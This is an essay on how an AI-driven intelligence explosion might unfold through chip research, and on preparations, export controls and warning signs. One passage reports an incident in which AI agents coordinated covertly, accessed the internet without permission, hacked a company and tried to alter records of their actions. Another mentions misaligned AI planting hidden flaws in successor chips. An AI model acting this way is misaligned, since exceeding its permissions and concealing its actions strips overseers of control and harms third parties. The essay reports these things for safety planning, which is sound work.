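Computing is an example of rapid progress in one area without faster growth in the whole economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the American economy kept growing at around 2% a year. Computing power therefore rose by eight orders of magnitude, more than the six that Davidson and colleagues think chip technology has left.

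Another huge improvement in chips would therefore not guarantee a huge change in the economy. But earlier computers needed people to decide what to compute and to act on the answer. AI that could also do those tasks would remove some of the weak links that kept growth at 2%, so past growth is a better guide to the future if people still have to do many tasks.

Slow institutions are mainly a reason to expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, but after a fizzle they would also slow AI progress. In a software explosion, one company can write, test and use a better algorithm on its own. To get better chips, it depends on chipmakers that test new tools for a year or more, suppliers that guard their data, and officials who approve factories and power lines. If those organisations are slow to change, the next generation of AI will take longer to arrive.

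Kapoor and colleagues respond to bottlenecks by asking what could be changed. For drug development, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. Chip companies could similarly share more data with AI developers or give urgent test wafers priority.

Binder doubts that institutions could do more than delay an industrial explosion. If one country kept out robots, another could gain a much larger industrial base by allowing them. That competitive pressure is real, but it works more slowly for advanced chips than for ordinary factories, because a country that allows robots still can't make leading chips without machines and skills that a few companies elsewhere control.

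In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers. Large economic gains require AI to strengthen nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could add little to growth and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

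## What should be prepared if the start is slow?

If AI progress becomes very fast only after a software-only intelligence explosion fizzles, governments and companies will have years of experience with powerful AI before the fastest phase begins. They could use those years to make AI safer and agree on rules. They could also decide that the danger has passed and let their preparations lapse.

### What the extra time is worth

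MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. People don't think or negotiate any faster, so the effect is much the same as if technology kept its normal pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A slow start would postpone most of this time pressure.

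The extra time would help most where defences require physical work. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. A five-year lull would therefore help more with building vaccine factories than with repairing software.

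Safety researchers would also have more time to study each generation of AI. Ord worries that fast self-improvement would make the jumps between models so large that society could not learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. If the start is slow, those models would stay in use for years.

There is plenty to learn from incidents involving existing AI. Chan and colleagues describe one in 2026, in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. AI that can do this would be dangerous even during a lull in AI progress.

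Developers might not use the extra time for safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. After a fizzle, a developer could move its AI researchers to safety as easily as to chips, but better chips make money. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could change these incentives with tax breaks, prizes and grants of computing power.

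A lull would also give rivals a chance to catch up. Suppose one company is four months ahead, roughly the gap between the best closed models and open ones, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. If AI were progressing at ten times today's pace, that lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, but during a lull it would equal four months or less. Ord lists the widening of leads during rapid progress as one reason fast self-improvement could let one developer win everything.

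### How a lull could mislead people

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a "boiling the frog" problem, in which each advance is so modest that people never agree that something serious is happening. A fizzle would make this worse because people who had warned about a software explosion would seem to have been wrong, and their warnings about chips would sound like an excuse.

If a software-only explosion failed, there would still be about an even chance, on Forethought's estimates, that software and chips together could sustain acceleration. That chance is far too high to justify abandoning preparations, although sceptics would be right that some causes of the failure would hold back chips too.

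Waiting for clear evidence would use up most of the warning time. Suppose the first doubling of chip performance takes two years and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The fourth doubling is the first to take less than a year, and it ends five and a half years after the start, when chips are 16 times as good. They are a thousand times as good 27 months later. If no doubling can take less than six months, going from 16 to a thousand times takes a little over three years.

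A government that waited for chips to double within a year would therefore have two or three years to act. Chan and colleagues say legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. The government would also see the evidence late, because the chips on sale in any year use ideas up to three years old.

One remedy is to agree in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a clearly defined trigger point, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. That trigger suits a software explosion. In the bumpy scenario, it would be reached before or during the first surge, and the fizzle would then make it look like a false alarm. There would be no second trigger to warn people when AI took over chip research.

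If the start is slow, preparation should therefore include a separate trigger for chips, based on the share of chip research that AI does. If software has clearly fizzled and the returns to chip research stay at their historical level, the two loops can accelerate together once that share reaches about 8%, but progress becomes very fast only at about 50%. A trigger at 20% would fall between those levels and leave some years to respond. If the returns are lower, AI would have to do a larger share before the loops accelerate, so the trigger might come too early, but that would be less harmful than coming too late.

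A good trigger is useless if nobody is ready to respond to it. A team that waits five years for an emergency may lose its budget and its experienced staff. Chan and colleagues recommend creating and maintaining emergency plans, and running war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. During a lull, maintaining the plans would be harder than creating them. Governments could help by giving reporting rules no expiry date and rehearsing the plans every year. A rehearsal for a chip-driven explosion would need people to play ASML, TSMC and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments as well as the AI companies.

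### Who would hold power

The type of explosion affects who controls it. Davidson and colleagues expect the owners of existing chips and algorithms to control a software explosion. It would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and leading developers. If the explosion were large enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead of everyone else.

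In an AI-technology explosion, the owners of chips and algorithms would still have direct control, but they would need new chips. That would give indirect power to the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and to their governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

These suppliers have little leverage in a software explosion, because it runs on chips they have already delivered. They have more when progress depends on each new generation of chips, because they can refuse to deliver the next one. The Dutch government, for example, could hold up new advanced fabs by blocking exports of ASML's machines, but it could use the AI that runs on those fabs' chips only if it also had models and data centres, or an agreement with a country that did.

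The suppliers' leverage may not last either. Once an AI system has learned from TSMC's records, TSMC's knowledge is no longer scarce, although its fabs still are. Suppliers that want access to the best models or a say in safety rules would do better to ask for these before they share their data.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to do this soon, because they lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs. After a fizzle, many of them might already have lost it. Chip engineers, such as those who work on process and lithography, would still have influence and could organize in a similar way. They work for only a few companies.

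A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, because it also needs mines, construction and energy. Davidson and colleagues expect it to involve countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand their industry quickly and have permissive regulations. They add that authoritarian countries might generally have an advantage over democracies. Slower progress could therefore spread power among more countries but give more of it to governments with fewer internal checks. Whether this is better than control by one American company depends on what that company would do and who could restrain it.

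The bumpy scenario mixes these cases. A company that led a limited software explosion would start the lull with better AI than anyone else, which it could use to design its own chips. If the lull lasted several years, rivals would probably catch up in software, and the advantage would shift to whoever received the newest chips first. TSMC would strongly influence who that was, because several of the rivals depend on its fabs.

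### Export controls and China's position

The United States already uses the chip supply chain to limit what China can do with AI. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule that adds scrutiny of sales to data centres abroad and extends licence requirements to five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in countries under US arms embargoes, including China (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026).

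Chinese companies had been getting around the earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The new rule treats this remote access as an export. The news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reports that companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. It also cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China and that the rule has already delayed or cancelled AI cloud business worth $12.58 billion. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts can run 750,000 to a million chips.

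These figures support Davidson and colleagues' view that China would be at a disadvantage in an AI-technology explosion. Chinese companies would have little reason to rent or smuggle Nvidia's chips if Chinese factories could supply enough good ones. The Dutch government has also never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have had to print advanced chips with older equipment.

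The same figures show that some chips get past the controls. In 2024, US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into whether chips were being diverted to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that more than two years later, members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled the case. ChinaTechNews reports that the administration was also divided over how to regulate sales of advanced chips abroad. A policy that depends on steady enforcement for a decade would have to survive several such disputes.

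China also has leverage through optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that thousands of chips in a data centre can work together. The Washington think tank ITIF argued in November 2026 that restricting Chinese transceivers would slow the American AI build-out, because US manufacturers cannot replace the Chinese companies that dominate the market. US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response when the new chip rule came out, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A cut in transceiver supplies would limit how many chips American companies could use together, even though it would not make any chip worse. Davidson and colleagues' view that China becomes important mainly in a full-stack explosion is therefore too simple.

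If the start is slow, the controls could lose value over time. In a year-long software explosion, a country that lacks chips at the beginning has little chance of catching up. Over a ten-year lull, it could develop its own chips and machines with help from AI researchers, and the controls give it a strong reason to try.

But if fast progress then arrives, any remaining gap in chip technology matters much more. At the recent pace of improvement, chips that are two years behind provide about half as much computing power per dollar as the best ones. If computing power per dollar doubled every six months, they would provide a sixteenth as much.

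A slow start could make both a pre-emptive attack and an agreement more likely. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might threaten or attack a rival before the rival's advantage became decisive. A country might not notice a software explosion in time to do this, but a chip-driven one would give it years to see the gap coming. The most important factories would also be in known places, many of them in Taiwan. The same years would give governments more time to reach an agreement.

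### Preparations that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse identify several kinds of preparation that people can't leave until later. A common argument for doing little now is that superintelligent AI, if it is safe, will solve the other problems itself, and they accept this in some cases. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better.

Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately powerful AI to seize control of a country or company. A wiser AI built later could not undo this if the same group controlled it.

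Other preparations take a long time no matter how good the AI is. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, political leaders serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn. Precedents also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and that countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons. The new US chip rule may set a similar precedent, because it treats computing time as something a government can license. A later agreement to limit dangerous AI research could use the same legal approach.

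Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a country that has already won no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. Before the outcome is known, a country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having them all.

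A slow start weakens the first two reasons to hurry and complicates the third. Expert-level AI would be available during the lull to help draft treaties, test policies and look for attempts to seize power, and there would be time to elect and train people. But officials would have to be able to use the AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Washington and London could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the purchasing and security rules that caused this takes few resources and is useful in any scenario.

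A limited software explosion would show which company or country was ahead, and the leader might lose interest in agreements to share. Dependence on foreign chip suppliers could restore some of that interest, because a lead in software would no longer guarantee a lead in AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want democratic countries to spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves, so that no single country or company controls them all. This would take years, and a lull would be a good time to do it. If several countries could make the best chips, an accident or war in one would do less damage, but no country could stop a dangerous intelligence explosion by withholding its part of the supply chain. Governments could keep more of their ability to stop one by agreeing on shared conditions for supplying chips before they build the duplicate factories.

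One proposal for slowing an explosion is to start it earlier. Faster work on algorithms now would leave less room for improvement when AI takes over the research, so the peak rate of progress would be lower. The same argument applies to chips, because human engineers are already using up the room for improvement left in conventional CMOS. But faster progress also brings dangerous abilities forward, when safeguards are weakest. Starting earlier makes sense only if a lower peak is worth more than extra time now, and after a fizzle, people would already have much of that benefit without having brought those abilities forward.

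### Rules for AI companies, applied to chips

Chan and colleagues set three priorities for policymakers. They should find out how far AI companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt. Nearly all the details concern software, but many of the measures would also help with chips:

| Proposal | How well it carries over to chip research |
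|---|---|
| Regular reports on how much research AI does and how fast progress is | Well, if chip designers, fabs and toolmakers report too |
| Independent auditors who work inside the company | Partly; chipmakers would fear for their trade secrets |
| Limits on how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period | Well; the limit can apply whatever caused the rise |
| Power to pause particular AI work in data centres | Well for chip design; it would not stop people's work in laboratories |
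| Isolated networks for some work by AI researchers | Poorly; chip research needs many firms to exchange data |
| Checks that countries are keeping an agreement | Better than for software; advanced fabs are few and hard to hide |
| Emergency plans, checks on government power, medical defences | Fully; they do not depend on what drives the explosion |

The main gap is who has to report. Chan and colleagues would place the strictest requirements on companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. TSMC and ASML would probably not qualify, even if AI did most of their research, because they don't build frontier AI. A rule for chips would have to depend on how much of a company's chip research AI does, whoever made the AI. Several governments would also have to adopt it, since no single country has all the important companies.

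Auditors have worked inside sensitive industries before. Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. Chipmakers guard their process recipes closely, so they would probably accept government inspectors with a legal duty of secrecy more readily than private auditors who also work for rivals.

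Governments can also misuse controls. Chan and colleagues worry that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. This is easier to do with chips, because officials who issue export licences already decide which companies and countries get them.

Chip research adds another safety problem. Misaligned AI systems, meaning those with goals their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of their successors, as Chan and colleagues put it. They could also hide a weakness in a circuit, where it would be much harder to remove than in software. Accidental errors in AI-designed circuits already get past tests. Better verification methods would make chips more reliable and hidden flaws harder to plant. Chip companies have commercial reasons to develop these methods during a lull, though they would look mainly for accidental errors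 rather than sabotage.

### Four signs to watch during a lull

A few measurements would help people distinguish a lasting slowdown from the early part of a chip-driven acceleration:

| Sign | Recent level | What a change would mean | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of chip research | Unknown | A steady rise means the chip loop is getting stronger | Nobody, across the industry |
| Time from the start of a design to good working chips | About three to four years for a typical leading chip | A large fall means progress could reach a higher peak | Nobody regularly; companies announce single cases |
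| Chip performance per dollar | Rising about 1.4-fold a year | Faster growth means better research is reaching the market | Epoch AI |
| Effective compute | Rising about tenfold a year | Faster growth means AI progress as a whole is speeding up | Epoch AI and others, from rough estimates |

AI's share of chip research is the earliest sign and probably the most important. Davidson and colleagues describe the share of tasks that are automated as observable. In principle it is, but someone would have to collect the data.

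Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose metrics for AI companies that could be adapted to chip firms, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how its research budget divides between people and equipment such as computers. Many publicly traded chip companies already publish their research spending, so outsiders could start with those figures. If a company spent much more on AI and designed more chips with the same number of engineers, AI would probably be doing more of the work. Layoffs in a recession could look similar, which is one reason to use several metrics. For sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

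The time from design to working chips corresponds to what Ord calls generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their feedback loops take, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Extending this to chips would need a common definition. The published figures for OpenAI's first chip differ by months depending on when the count starts, and they leave out the time to reach a good yield. Reporting the time for each stage separately would be better. If design time fell to a few weeks while fabs took as long as ever, progress could speed up once but could not keep accelerating for long.

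Performance per dollar is the easiest sign to check, but it is the slowest to change. It also depends on chip companies' prices, so analysts should track performance per watt too.

Analysts should report the gains from software, better chips and additional chips separately, because growth in total effective compute shows whether AI as a whole is speeding up but not why. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this growth to slow to about fivefold a year, on average, over the next decade even if existing trends continued, as training runs reached limits on power. A fall from tenfold to fivefold could therefore happen without a software explosion having fizzled, and a return to tenfold could come from companies buying more chips rather than from the chip loop starting.

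The earliest useful warning would be that AI was doing a growing share of chip research and design and production times were falling, while performance per dollar and effective compute still looked normal. Early data can't confirm or rule out an explosion, so governments should respond with cheap, reversible steps, such as more frequent reporting and rehearsals of emergency plans. They could draft limits on AI capabilities at the same time, and impose them if performance per dollar also began to rise faster.
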